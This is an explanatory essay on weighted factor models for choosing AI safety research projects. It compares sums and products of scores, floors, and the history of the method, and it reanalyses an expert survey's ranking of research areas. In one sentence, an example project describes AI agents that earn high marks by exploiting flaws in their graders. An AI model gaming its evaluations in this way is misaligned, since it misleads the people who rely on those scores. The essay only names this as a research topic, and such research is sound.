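# Weighted factor models and decision matrices for choosing AI safety research projects

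## What a weighted factor model is

A weighted factor model is a table for choosing among options that differ in several ways. The options go in the rows and the features that matter go in the columns. Someone scores every option on every feature, multiplies each score by a weight that sets how much the feature counts, and adds up the results to get a total for each option. People have used such tables to rank sites for nuclear waste and to pick a condominium. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, a researcher or a small organization can use one to choose the next project.

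A small research group needs a way to choose projects because it can often name many more worth doing than it could finish in a year. Mottley and Newton (1959), of the drug company Pfizer, wrote in *The Selection of Projects for Industrial Research* that research organizations tend to propose problems faster than anyone can supply the resources to work on them. AI tools may be widening the gap. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and also that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey covered scientists in general, but safety researchers who run experiments on language models probably feel the same pressure.

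The group also wants a choice it can defend to a funder, to a colleague whose idea lost, or to itself six months later. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for the British public sector, lists this among the main advantages over informal judgement. The criteria, scores and weights are all visible, so anyone who disagrees with the result can find the number they dispute and propose another.

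Many people in and around AI safety begin with three factors: importance, or how much it would matter to solve a problem; tractability, or how far extra effort would advance the solution; and neglectedness, or how little others are already doing. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines these factors so that they multiply. (80,000 Hours credits the original framework to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.) Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent solved per percent of extra resources, and neglectedness is the percent of extra resources that one more person or dollar represents. The middle units cancel, so the product is the good done per extra person or dollar. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of the 80,000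 Hours career guide, points out that the same factors can compare projects within one area as well as whole problems. For personal decisions, 80,000 Hours adds a fourth factor, personal fit.

A research group may also care about things like whether a result would arrive in time to influence anyone, or whether the work would train a new member. These have no obvious place in that chain of units, but a weighted factor model can include them as extra columns, which is a large part of its appeal.

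### The table and the formula

A decision matrix is any table with options in the rows, criteria in the columns, and an entry for each option on each criterion. Dodgson and colleagues call it a performance matrix and illustrate it with seven toasters and six criteria, including price, adjustable slot width and evenness of toasting. The entries are a mix of prices, ticks and stars, so the buyer can't sensibly add them up and has to compare the toasters by eye. The buyer can rule out a toaster if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Dodgson and colleagues call this dominance and note that it is rare in practice. Usually each option is better at something, and the buyer has to decide how much of one feature to give up for more of another.

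A weighted factor model makes that decision explicit. All the entries become scores on a common scale, here 0 to 10 with higher always better, and each criterion gets a weight. The weights sum to 1. For a table with *n* criteria:

total = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weightₙ × scoreₙ)

The British civil service's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) centers on the same formula, under the name "linear additive model". Since the weights sum to 1, the total is a weighted average of the scores and stays on the same 0 to 10 scale.

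Weights work as exchange rates between criteria. If importance has a weight of 0.4 and neglectedness 0.2, one extra point of importance adds as much to the total as two extra points of neglectedness. A high score on one criterion can therefore make up for a low score on another, which the literature calls compensation.

The formula also assumes that a point on one criterion is worth the same whatever the scores on the others. According to the Government Analysis Function, one warning sign that this assumption may not hold is a participant who hesitates to state a preference because "it depends" on some other criterion. Importance and tractability seem to depend on each other in this way, since easy progress on a trivial problem is worth little. This is a reason to multiply their scores instead of adding them.

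### Four projects in one table

A group of three people has six months and four candidate projects.

- Project A tests whether models' written reasoning, the step-by-step text that many language models produce before they answer, reflects what actually drove their answers.
- Project B builds a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, of agents gaming their graders. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and some earn high marks by exploiting flaws in the scoring.
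- Project C is theoretical work on when training preserves an agent's willingness to let people correct it.
- Project D replicates a published result in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, on larger open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The group scores each project on importance, tractability, neglectedness and team fit, meaning how well the work suits these three people's skills. The weights appear in the column headings.

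| Project | Importance (0.4) | Tractability (0.3) | Neglectedness (0.2) | Team fit (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: written reasoning | 7 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
| B: grader-gaming benchmark | 6 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6.3 |
| C: theory of correction | 10 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6.9 |
| D: interpretability replication | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |

The scores and weights are invented to show how the arithmetic works, so they shouldn't be read as a judgment of these four kinds of research.

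For project C, the sum is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.0 + 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 6.9. The full ranking is C, D, A, B. No project dominates another, so the scores alone could not have determined this ranking.

C leads D by 0.3 points. It scores five points higher on importance, which adds 2.0 to its lead, and seven points lower on tractability, which subtracts 2.1, so these two differences almost cancel. C also gains 0.6 from neglectedness and loses 0.2 on team fit. Although the group might describe its choice as one of importance over tractability, C comes out ahead because few other people work on it. This takes a minute to find in the table and can't be seen from a total of 6.9 alone.

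The Government Analysis Function points out that the zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so differences between totals are meaningful but ratios are not. For example, C's lead over D (0.3) is three times D's lead over A (0.1). C's total is also about 10% higher than B's (6.9 against 6.3), but that does not mean C is about 10% better.

### Where the tool came from

Industrial laboratories were scoring research projects decades before people used spreadsheets to do it. Mottley and Newton scored proposals on criteria such as likelihood of success, time to completion, cost and expected gain, then used the combined scores to choose a research program for a given budget. Clarke (1974), in *Decision-Making in Technologically Based Organizations*, a literature review for the Canadian government, gives an example of this kind of model. A project rated 4 if it had a 90% chance of technical success and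 1 if it had a 25% chance. It also rated 4 if it was cheap and 1 if it was very expensive. The evaluator then multiplied the ratings together. Clarke lists two variations, which are adding the ratings instead of multiplying them and giving more important criteria extra weight. A weighted factor model does both. Other scoring models soon followed Mottley and Newton's, including one for engineering projects in Dean and Nishry's *Scoring and Profitability Models for Evaluating and Selecting Engineering Projects* (1965).

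Managers were slow to adopt formal selection models. Clarke cites a 1969 count by the management researcher W. E. Souder, who found 41 of them in the literature, only 14 of which had been used on a real problem. The explanations Clarke collected are mostly complaints that the models left out things research managers cared about, dealt badly with uncertainty, and needed data that nobody had. Many of these models were far more elaborate than a scoring table, though, and a later review by Souder rated scoring models among the easier and cheaper kinds to use.

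The theory came from multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of decision theory for choices with several objectives. Dodgson and colleagues trace it to work in the 1940s and 1950s on consistent preferences under uncertainty, and credit Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book with the first complete exposition. Keeney and Raiffa's general model includes uncertainty and lets criteria interact. It reduces to a plain weighted sum when the analyst leaves out uncertainty and can reasonably treat the criteria as independent. Dodgson and colleagues recommend the plain version for most purposes because more people can use and follow it, and they describe the whole approach as an aid to thinking that should not determine the decision.

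Analysts used the method to rank five possible sites for American nuclear waste. The Department of Energy then announced that it would investigate the sites ranked first, third and fifth. Congress opened an inquiry, and opponents filed 46 lawsuits. The inquiry supported the analysis but found the department's decision process flawed. There was a good reason not to simply take the top three, because investigating two very similar sites at once would waste money. Keeney ran a new analysis to find the best combination, and it did not include the fifth-ranked site.

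Under British government policy, officials making public spending decisions may use the method only to narrow a long list, and must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist, according to a guide from the Government Analysis Function. The guide also repeats an official warning against "simple scoring and weighting", where people assign points without a shared idea of what a criterion means. Three researchers who fill in a spreadsheet over an afternoon are doing something quite close to this.

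### The spreadsheet method

In November 2016, Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) described a simpler form of the tool in *Using a Spreadsheet to Make Good Decisions*, a post on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Hurford called the method not particularly novel but quite underused. Colleagues at Charity Science Health had relied on it for years to decide questions as different as where to live and which charity to start. For the charity question, they narrowed 30 candidate interventions to eight and then to five.

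An updated version of the post, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Modelling*, comes from an organization that helps people found charities. It suggests somewhere between three and twelve criteria. The procedure has ten steps, here in condensed form:

1. Define the goal.
2. List many plausible ways to reach it.
3. Choose the criteria.
4. Give each criterion a weight.
5. Rate the options quickly by intuition, for instance as high, medium or low.
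6. Write down research questions whose answers would show how well each option meets the criteria.
7. Do shallow research on the most promising options.
8. Calculate the weighted scores, then re-rate and re-rank the options in light of the research.
9. Pick the top few and research them more deeply, or try them out on a small scale.
10. Repeat steps 8 and 9 until confident enough to decide.

Very little of this process is arithmetic. Hurford's original list has no calculations, and Charity Entrepreneurship's update added the weighted scores in step 8. Some of the original examples stop at a decision matrix. In the copy of Hurford's post on LessWrong, another discussion forum, the hiring example rates five fictional applicants as high, medium or low on seven criteria, without a total. The condominium example converts everything into dollars, including a $500 bonus for a balcony, so it needs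 no separate weights.

One commenter there, who had used such spreadsheets a lot, conceded that the scores are subjective but thought that arguing over specific weights and scores was often more productive than arguing over whole options. The commenter also liked it when the winner "feels" wrong, because people can learn what they really value by working out which weight would have to change. AIM, which now runs the Charity Entrepreneurship program, still recommends the approach for both small and large decisions in *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model*.

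For the group with four projects, the scores in the table would be first guesses, made somewhere around step 5. In step 6, the group might ask whether the code behind the interpretability result is public, which affects D's 9 for tractability, or whether anyone has proved even a toy version of the result sought in C, which affects C's 2. A few days of reading could move either score by a point or two. One point of tractability changes a project's total by 0.3, which is C's entire lead over D, so the group would do well to do that reading, and perhaps try out both projects for a week or two, before committing the six months.

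## Adding scores or multiplying them

Anyone who builds a weighted factor model has to decide how to combine the scores. Most people add them, as the group with four projects did. The main alternative is a weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

total = score₁^weight₁ × score₂^weight₂ × … × scoreₙ^weightₙ

The weights still sum to 1, so the total still lies between 0 and 10. Statisticians call this total a weighted geometric mean. For project C, the theoretical work on correction, it is 10^0.4 × 2^0.3 × 9^0.2 × 5^0.1 = 2.512 × 1.231 × 1.552 × 1.175 = 5.64. People who start from importance, tractability and neglectedness often skip the weights and multiply those three scores, which for C gives 10 × 2 × 9 = 180.

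| Project | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Importance × tractability × neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: theory of correction | 6.9 (1st) | 5.64 (4th) | 180 (3rd) |
| D: interpretability replication | 6.6 (2nd) | 6.40 (1st) | 270 (1st) |
| A: written reasoning | 6.5 (3rd) | 6.34 (2nd) | 196 (2nd) |
| B: grader-gaming benchmark | 6.3 (4th) | 5.93 (3rd) | 144 (4th) |

With the same scores and weights, C falls from first in the weighted sum to last in the weighted product because it scores only 2 for tractability. In the sum, each point of tractability adds 0.3 to the total, wherever it comes on the scale. In the product, the effect depends on the ratio between scores. Going from 2 to 3 raises the total by 13%, while going from 8 to 9 raises it by less than 4%, so a very low score reduces the total sharply.

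The plain product puts C slightly ahead of B, mostly because it leaves out team fit, where C scored 5 and B scored 9. Dropping team fit from the weighted product would also put C just ahead of B.

### When adding works

Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book states the basic condition for adding scores, preferential independence. A set of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest if the trade-offs a person would accept within the set don't depend on the levels of the criteria outside it. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, restate the main theorem. With three or more criteria, some additive formula reproduces a person's preferences if and only if every set of criteria meets this condition.

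The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a group scores projects on speed, rigor and relevance to policy. It might give up two points of rigor for one point of speed on a project meant to inform a government decision next month, but it might refuse the same trade on a project with no policy relevance. The amount of rigor the group would give up for speed then depends on a third criterion, and no fixed set of weights can represent that.

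Even when a person's preferences pass the test, the scores they naturally write down may not add up correctly. The theorem guarantees only that some way of scoring each criterion will. Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who values a life by multiplying its quality (from 0, comparable to death, to 1, perfect health) by the square root of its length in years and by a term for consumption. This person's preferences pass the test because the logarithms of the three terms add. But an analyst who asks for the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1 will probably hear 0.6, while an additive model needs about 0.45. To find that number, the analyst has to ask a much harder question, which is how many years of life the person would trade for each half of the improvement. Smith and Dyer say that almost no one does this in practice.

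The mistake can reverse a ranking. Under this person's formula, with consumption held equal, 18 years at a quality of 0.5 are worth more than 2 years in perfect health (0.5 × √18 = 2.12, against 1 × √2 = 1.41). But if quality and length are scored separately, each from 0 for the worst level considered to 1 for the best, and averaged with equal weights, the shorter life scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.49. These scores take quality from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years, with length still scored by its square root.

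The condition that fails here is difference independence, as Smith and Dyer call it. It requires an improvement on one criterion to be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Importance and tractability seem to violate it too. If tractability is the share of a problem that six months of work would solve, going from 20% to 40% is worth ten times as much on a problem that matters ten times as much. But in the group's table, two extra points of tractability add 0.6 however important the problem is.

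When outcomes are uncertain, Keeney and Raiffa use a stricter condition called additive independence, which a group can check by comparing two imaginary coin flips. In the first, heads gives a project that is both important and tractable, and tails gives one that is neither. In the second, heads gives an important but intractable project, and tails gives a tractable but unimportant one. Both gambles offer an even chance of importance and an even chance of tractability, so someone who adds the two scores should be indifferent between them. Most people choosing research projects would presumably take the first gamble, since neither project in the second would achieve much.

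### When multiplying works

Multiplying scores makes sense when every factor is necessary, so that a project with none of one factor is worthless however well it scores on the rest. *Weighted factor models*, an EA Forum post, argues for multiplying with deliberately silly examples. Its author had used such models at Ambitious Impact (AIM) and the Good Food Institute Europe. In one example, a charity is choosing a country in which to treat a fictional disease. Saludistan has the highest weighted sum, 7.00, despite having no cases of the disease, because it has no diagnostic tools, no rival charities and an easy registration process. Its weighted product is 0, and the country with the highest product scores between 5 and 9 on every factor. In another example, president of the United States comes out as the best job for the author under the weighted sum, although the author is Dutch and ineligible.

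The weighted sum has a similar problem with project C. If the group lowered C's tractability to 0, meaning that six months of work would achieve nothing, C would still score 6.3, level with B, which is a feasible benchmark.

Not every set of criteria works like this. *Weighted factor models* gives the example of choosing a book. A reader would ideally like one that is both exciting and funny, but a very exciting book with no jokes can still be the best choice, even though multiplying its scores would give it a total of zero.

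Adding scores can also rule out all-rounders. Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply?*, gives the example of three job candidates. One scores 9 for skill and 1 for personality, another scores 1 and 9, and the third scores 4 and 4. The all-rounder can't win under any choice of weights, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of at least 5. Multiplying the unweighted scores gives 9, 9 and 16, so the all-rounder wins. Tofallis also recounts a story about a Polish law that required more openness about the weights used in public tenders. According to the researcher Andrzej Wierzbicki, organizers soon found that they had to pick either the cheapest and worst offer or the most expensive and best one.

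For deciding between the two formulas, Tofallis suggests a test:

1. Pick the most familiar criterion and ask how many units of it you would give up for one more unit of another.
2. Ask whether you would keep trading at that rate until you reached either end of the range found among the options. If so, and if the same holds for every other criterion, add.
3. If not, ask the same questions in percentages, starting from the middle of each range. If a fixed percentage rate is acceptable throughout, multiply.
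4. If neither rate is acceptable, neither formula strictly applies.

In the weighted sum, the group's weights make four points of tractability worth three points of importance. A project that scores 10 for importance and 2 for tractability therefore ties with one that scores 7 and 6, if their other scores are equal. If all three members clearly prefer the second project, the sum doesn't describe their preferences. In the weighted product, the weights apply to percentage changes, so 1% more tractability raises the total by about 0.3%, and 1% more importance raises it by about 0.4%.

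Some evidence from outside research funding suggests that the choice matters. Tofallis reports that George Kondraske tried to predict the prices of 257 diamonds from their carat, cut, color and clarity. Multiplying the four explained 85% of the variation in price, and adding them explained 28%. The United Nations Development Programme changed its Human Development Index from a sum to a product in 2010, after critics objected that the sum treated health, education and income as perfect substitutes.

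But the choice often makes little difference. When Tofallis multiplied four measures of 83 British business schools, the schools' ranks differed from those in a published additive ranking by less than one place on average. The two methods differ most when an option has a very low score on any factor, as C does.

### The price of multiplying

A weighted product reacts strongly to errors in low scores. One commenter on *Weighted factor models*, whose organization uses weighted products to compare countries, warned that the additive version may be preferable when the data are poor. Project C shows why:

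| C's tractability score | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 (tied 1st) | 4.58 (4th) |
| 2 | 6.9 (1st) | 5.64 (4th) |
| 3 | 7.2 (1st) | 6.37 (2nd) |
| 4 | 7.5 (1st) | 6.94 (1st) |

Raising one uncertain score by two points moves C from last to first in the weighted product, while C stays first in the sum throughout. This could support either formula. The sum is stable because whether C can succeed at all has little effect on it. The product makes the ranking depend heavily on whether C can succeed, which may well be correct, but the group then needs a good estimate of C's chance of success.

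Multiplying also requires scores with a true zero, where 0 means none of the quantity being measured. Temperature in Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. For a product to make sense, a tractability score of 0 has to mean no progress, and a 4 has to mean twice as much progress as a 2. *Weighted factor models* therefore recommends a scale from 0 to 10 over one from 1 to 10, and advises against multiplying scores rescaled so that 0 marks the average or the worst option on the list.

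Starting the numbers at 0 isn't enough by itself, though, because the group's scores are impressions and nobody has checked that a 4 is twice a 2. If the group had labelled the same levels from 1 to 11, every score would be one higher. The plain products would then be 420 for D, 330 for C, 320 for A and 252 for B, so C would overtake A just because the labels changed. The ranking by weighted sum would stay the same, since adding a constant to a column raises every total equally. Doubling every score in a column can change the ranking by weighted sum, but not the ranking by product.

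A group can use both multiplication and addition in the same table. Another commenter on the same post suggested multiplying the factors that lead to a single effect and then adding the different effects. Importance, tractability and neglectedness all contribute to one effect, the project's progress on a safety problem. Training a new team member is a separate benefit, which the group gets even if the research fails. It makes sense to multiply the first three scores and then add the value of the training, if the group can express both in the same units.

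### Floors

A simpler way to limit compensation is to keep the sum and set a floor, or minimum score, on one criterion. The group drops any project that scores below the floor, whatever its total. A floor of 3 on tractability removes C, and D then leads the additive ranking with 6.6.

Floors work even with crude scales that have no true zero, because people only need to agree on which scores are higher. They are also easy to explain to a colleague whose project has just been eliminated.

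The drawback of a floor is that a single point can decide the outcome. C is excluded with a tractability score of 2 but wins with a total of 7.2 if it scores 3. Floors make most sense for actual requirements, such as access to a model that the experiment can't run without, and less sense for qualities that improve gradually. The group should also set the floor before it sees the totals, because otherwise it is easy to pick a number that excludes a winner the group doesn't like.

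### A survey that multiplied its ratings

The true zero and the floor both matter for a prominent ranking of AI safety research. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the most promising technical directions on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew, and 53 did.

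Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each area's ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They multiplied because they thought an area should do well on both. They ranked 76 areas, leaving out 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either statement.

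"Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns" ranked first. It covers forecasting what new abilities models will gain as they grow, and it scored 5.00 for importance, 4.25 for tractability and 21.25 for promise.

Adding the two averages instead of multiplying them would hardly change the top 15. Some areas would tie, but only "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning", on how language models reason internally, would overtake another, rising from twelfth to a tie for ninth. The two formulas give similar rankings because the averages near the top all lie between 3.5 and 5, and over such a narrow range a product behaves much like a sum. The difference is a little larger further down the list. "Access control and interface hardening", which has the widest gap between its two ratings (4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability), ranks 44th by product and would tie for 36th by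 sum.

The table shows the lower part of the top 15 under three formulas. The last column recodes the answers as 0 to 4 before multiplying.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product, 1–5 scale | Sum | Product, 0–4 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 8.50 | 10.50 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 8.43 | 10.20 |
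| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 8.50 | 10.00 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8.38 | 10.13 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 8.34 | 10.06 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 8.25 | 9.75 |

After the recoding, "Mechanistic understanding" falls to fourteenth, below "Evaluation methodology and metrics". For ratings *x* and *y*, (*x* − 1)(*y* − 1) = *xy* − (*x* + *y*) + 1, so recoding subtracts the sum of the two ratings from their product and adds 1. Among areas with similar products, those with more unequal ratings have larger sums, so their scores drop more.

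An agreement scale has no true zero, so neither coding is the right one. The scale measures how firmly someone accepts a statement. A respondent who strongly disagrees that an area would significantly reduce severe harm hasn't said that it would do nothing, or a fifth as much as an area rated 5. Two respondents could also strongly agree about areas whose benefits differ by a factor of 100. Survey researchers could just as well code the answers from −2 to 2, but then an area that everyone rated "strongly disagree" on both questions would get −2 × −2 = 4, the same as an area that everyone rated "strongly agree". Adding the scores gives the same ranking under all three codings. For ratings like these, adding and setting a floor on each rating seems safer than multiplying.

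O'Brien and colleagues wrote that their top 15 includes only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two entries average less than 4 for tractability: "Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions" (3.86) and "Mechanistic understanding" (3.50). In the full results, exactly 15 areas meet the stated minimum: the other 13 on the published list, plus "Transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols" and "Pluralistic value alignment", which ranked 16th and 19th. The published list is just the 15 areas with the highest products. "Mechanistic understanding" also appears in a separate table of areas that are important but less tractable, where it probably belongs.

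The number of ratings matters more than whether the scores are added or multiplied. The top area's perfect 5.00 is an average of three people's ratings. If one of them had answered 4, the average would have been 4.67, the product would have been 19.83, and the area would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

### Turning products into sums

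Some models that look additive are really products. Adding scores on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, because log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*.

80,000 Hours does this in its quantitative framework for comparing problems, where every two points mean a factor of ten. It estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. That makes factory farming more than 1,000 times as neglected, so its neglectedness score is more than six points higher. Adding the scores for scale (its name for importance), solvability (tractability) and neglectedness gives the logarithm of the good done per extra person or dollar. *Some things you might want to do*, a post from the survey team at the research organization Rethink Priorities, notes that this framework can count as a weighted factor model.

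Multiplying scores works only because each score stands for a measurable quantity. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes how 80,000 Hours redefined solvability, once a qualitative score, as the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. A percentage has a true zero, so it can be multiplied by other factors.

Multiplying scores that are already logarithms is therefore a mistake. Suppose one problem has 8 points for scale and 4 for solvability, and another has 6 for each. The first is ten times as large and a tenth as solvable, so the two are equally good, and both sums are 12. The products are 32 and 36, so multiplying wrongly ranks the second higher. A group that borrows scores from someone else's spreadsheet should first find out what one extra point means.

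The logarithm of a weighted product is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so the product requires preferential independence just as much as an ordinary sum does. If the amount of rigor the group would give up for a given gain in speed depends on policy relevance, multiplying the scores instead of adding them won't help.

Weights are also harder to justify when the factors being multiplied are real quantities. In the 80,000 Hours framework, each factor has a power of 1, so the units cancel. If importance had a power of 0.4 instead, a problem ten times as important would count for only about 2.5 times as much. The commenter who proposed adding up separate effects argued that factors with real units should usually have no weights, except when averaging several estimates of the same factor.

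### Should one factor be able to dominate?

A scale from 0 to 10 limits how high a score can go, unlike a logarithmic scale, and some people see that limit as an advantage. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model*, a description of the organization's 2019/2020 research process, calls it "sandboxing". In a cost-effectiveness estimate, one very large number can outweigh everything else, such as the number of beings an intervention would affect, even if the intervention has a very low chance of working. In a weighted factor model, each factor can add only so much to the total, so a mistake about one of them does limited harm.

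The cap depends on people using bounded scores. *Your tools aren't perfect*, another forum post, shows how raw population figures in a weighted sum can outweigh all the other columns. A weighted product of scores from 0 to 10 limits how much a single high score can raise a project's overall score, but a single score near zero can still pull the overall score close to zero.

When a commenter on *Weighted factor models* defended the cap, another replied that a dominant factor may dominate "for good reason". If one project matters 100 times as much as another, a table that hides this is misleading. Suppose a group scores the more important project 10 for importance and the other 4, a fairly typical spread for scores based on impressions. At a weight of 0.4, the difference is worth 2.4 points, which an eight-point lead in tractability cancels at a weight of 0.3. If the group multiplied real quantities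 instead, the less important project would need a 100-fold advantage on the other factors to catch up. Gaps this large are plausible. The gap in neglectedness was 1,000-fold, and 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

The disagreement is mostly about how much to trust a large number that might be wrong. Someone who sees a 10% chance that one project matters 100 times as much as another, and a 90% chance that they matter equally, should expect the first to matter about 11 times as much (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9). On that reasoning, ordinary doubt doesn't justify ignoring the number. Charity Entrepreneurship's argument is stronger if nobody can say whether the chance is 10% or 0.01%, as is common with long-term research. At 0.01%, the same calculation gives 1.01, so the first project would be expected to matter only about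 1% more.

A small group can reasonably compromise by calculating both a capped total and a rough uncapped product for each project. If the two methods rank the projects differently because of one number, spending a day checking that number is probably more useful than arguing further about the formula.

### One researcher's output

The researcher Nuño Sempere faced these questions when he tried to value research after the fact, using everything that another researcher, Ozzie Gooen, had posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Sempere rated each project holistically, then scored it from 0 to 4 on each element of a rubric, and combined the two into one estimate. His unit was the "quality-adjusted research paper", which he calibrated with reference examples ranging from a thousandth of a paper to a thousand papers.

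Sempere thought a project's value was closer to a product of factors such as scale, tractability and neglectedness than to a sum. He also suspected that he perceived the logarithm of each factor, so that a one-point difference in a score represented a fixed ratio in the factor itself. If so, he could add the rubric's weighted scores and exponentiate the result to recover the project's value.

The results didn't match Sempere's judgement. He tried several other transformations and settled on one that matched his judgement somewhat. He doesn't explain why the original idea failed, but one likely reason is that nobody had tied the rubric's points to fixed ratios, as 80,000 Hours does when it sets two points equal to a factor of ten. Once someone exponentiates the scores, being a point too generous on one element multiplies the whole estimate. The formula may also have been fine and the holistic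 judgements wrong, since Sempere had no independent measure of value to check either against.

Sempere rated Guesstimate, Gooen's tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, at roughly 10 to 100 papers or more, which was more than all the other projects combined. The next project, a forecasting platform called Foretold, was also rated higher than all the remaining ones combined. He rated his own evaluation exercise at 0.006 papers, so even his low estimate for Guesstimate is over 1,500 times as large. A weighted sum of scores from 0 to 4 could not show a gap of that size.

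This is weak evidence about research in general. It covers one person's work, and the figure for Guesstimate rests on a guess about the average value of the more than 17,000 models that people had built with it. Gooen, who advised on the exercise, pointed out that it took fairly little time and involved no user interviews. He also distinguished between a project's eventual value and its expected value. Some of the small posts that Sempere rated near zero were experiments in new areas, and each had a small chance of becoming Gooen's next main line of work.

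## Listing the projects and choosing the criteria

The scores of the group's four projects are so close that small choices about rows and columns can change the winner. C leads D by 0.3 points, and rewording one project or adding one column can easily move a total by more than that. People make these choices before they score anything, often with little debate.

### Describing the projects

The projects in a table should be of similar size. As described, C is an open problem, while D is a task with a clear end. Someone who gives C a 10 for importance is probably imagining the whole problem solved, which three people are unlikely to manage in six months. The group could describe C more narrowly, as an attempt to prove one result about a simplified agent. That result would matter less but be easier to get. If the group gave C a 6 for both importance and tractability, its total would fall from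 6.9 to 6.5, and it would tie with A for second place, behind D.

Filling in the same short form for every project helps. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, used an elaborate version called *Research Plan* (2024). Fellows had to give a description of at most 120 characters, an abstract of at most 1,000 characters, a threat model (how AI might cause serious harm), a theory of change (how the project would make that harm less likely), the main ways the project could fail, and the planned experiments and outputs. MATS expected this to take five to eight hours, which is too long for each of 20 rough ideas but reasonable for each of a final four.

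For a first pass, three lines per project are probably enough: the question, what will exist after six months, and who would use the result. For project A, the question might be whether a model still gives the same answer when someone alters a step in its written reasoning. The result would be measurements on five models, and the users would be developers who read the written reasoning for signs of trouble.

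The question should have more than one plausible answer. Dane Sherburn, a former MATS scholar, tests for this by checking whether any result he can imagine would change his mind, or whether he already knows roughly what he would learn (one of his tests in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023). If the group is already sure that written reasoning is sometimes misleading, project A should investigate how often this happens, or under what conditions.

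The table also needs a row for what the group would do if it started nothing new, because the top-ranked project is only the best one on the list. In *How (not) to choose a research project* (Garrett, Chu and Johannes, 2022), three MATS scholars recall that their mentor called their first idea the best he had heard yet, but they dropped it soon afterwards. In a footnote written in a simple cipher, they attribute his praise to the fact that theirs was among the first projects he had looked at and the others were even worse.

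For most groups, the natural comparison is the current project. In a 2024 interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that people in the middle of a project can usually see that continuing would be useful, but they also need to know what else they could be doing. Perez once spent about a fifth of his time having an outside firm write test questions for language models, while his main project produced some results. Over one weekend he tried having language models write the questions instead, and it worked so well that he dropped the main project without much deliberation.

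The row for the current project should cover only the work still to do. Time already spent shouldn't raise its score, but what the team learned may make the remaining work easier. Perez thinks a new researcher who gives a project 20 hours a week produces close to nothing, because reading, meetings and keeping up with the code take up most of that time. If the team has already done this groundwork for a project, that project can deserve a higher tractability score than a similar one without it.

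### Getting from an aim to a few criteria

Suppose the group's aim is to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI. When someone proposes a criterion, the others can ask why a higher score would be better. The criterion probably belongs in the table if the answer is that it serves this aim, but if the answer is another criterion, the proposed one may be only a means to that other criterion. For example, fast feedback is good mainly because it makes a useful result more likely within six months, which tractability is supposed to measure.

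The same question helps with a disagreement about interest. Sherburn and Garrett et al. both look for projects that interest them, while one mentor's group at MATS tells applicants on its page to put impact over interest. If interest matters because people work better on things they enjoy, it belongs within team fit, at a modest weight. It needs its own column only if the group values enjoying the work for its own sake, which is also a reasonable aim.

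A criterion also has to distinguish between the projects. Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) rated research areas from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Four areas of alignment research (including honest AI and making models averse to seeking power) and resistance to deliberate attacks all got three dots for importance. Importance therefore doesn't affect how those five areas rank against each other.

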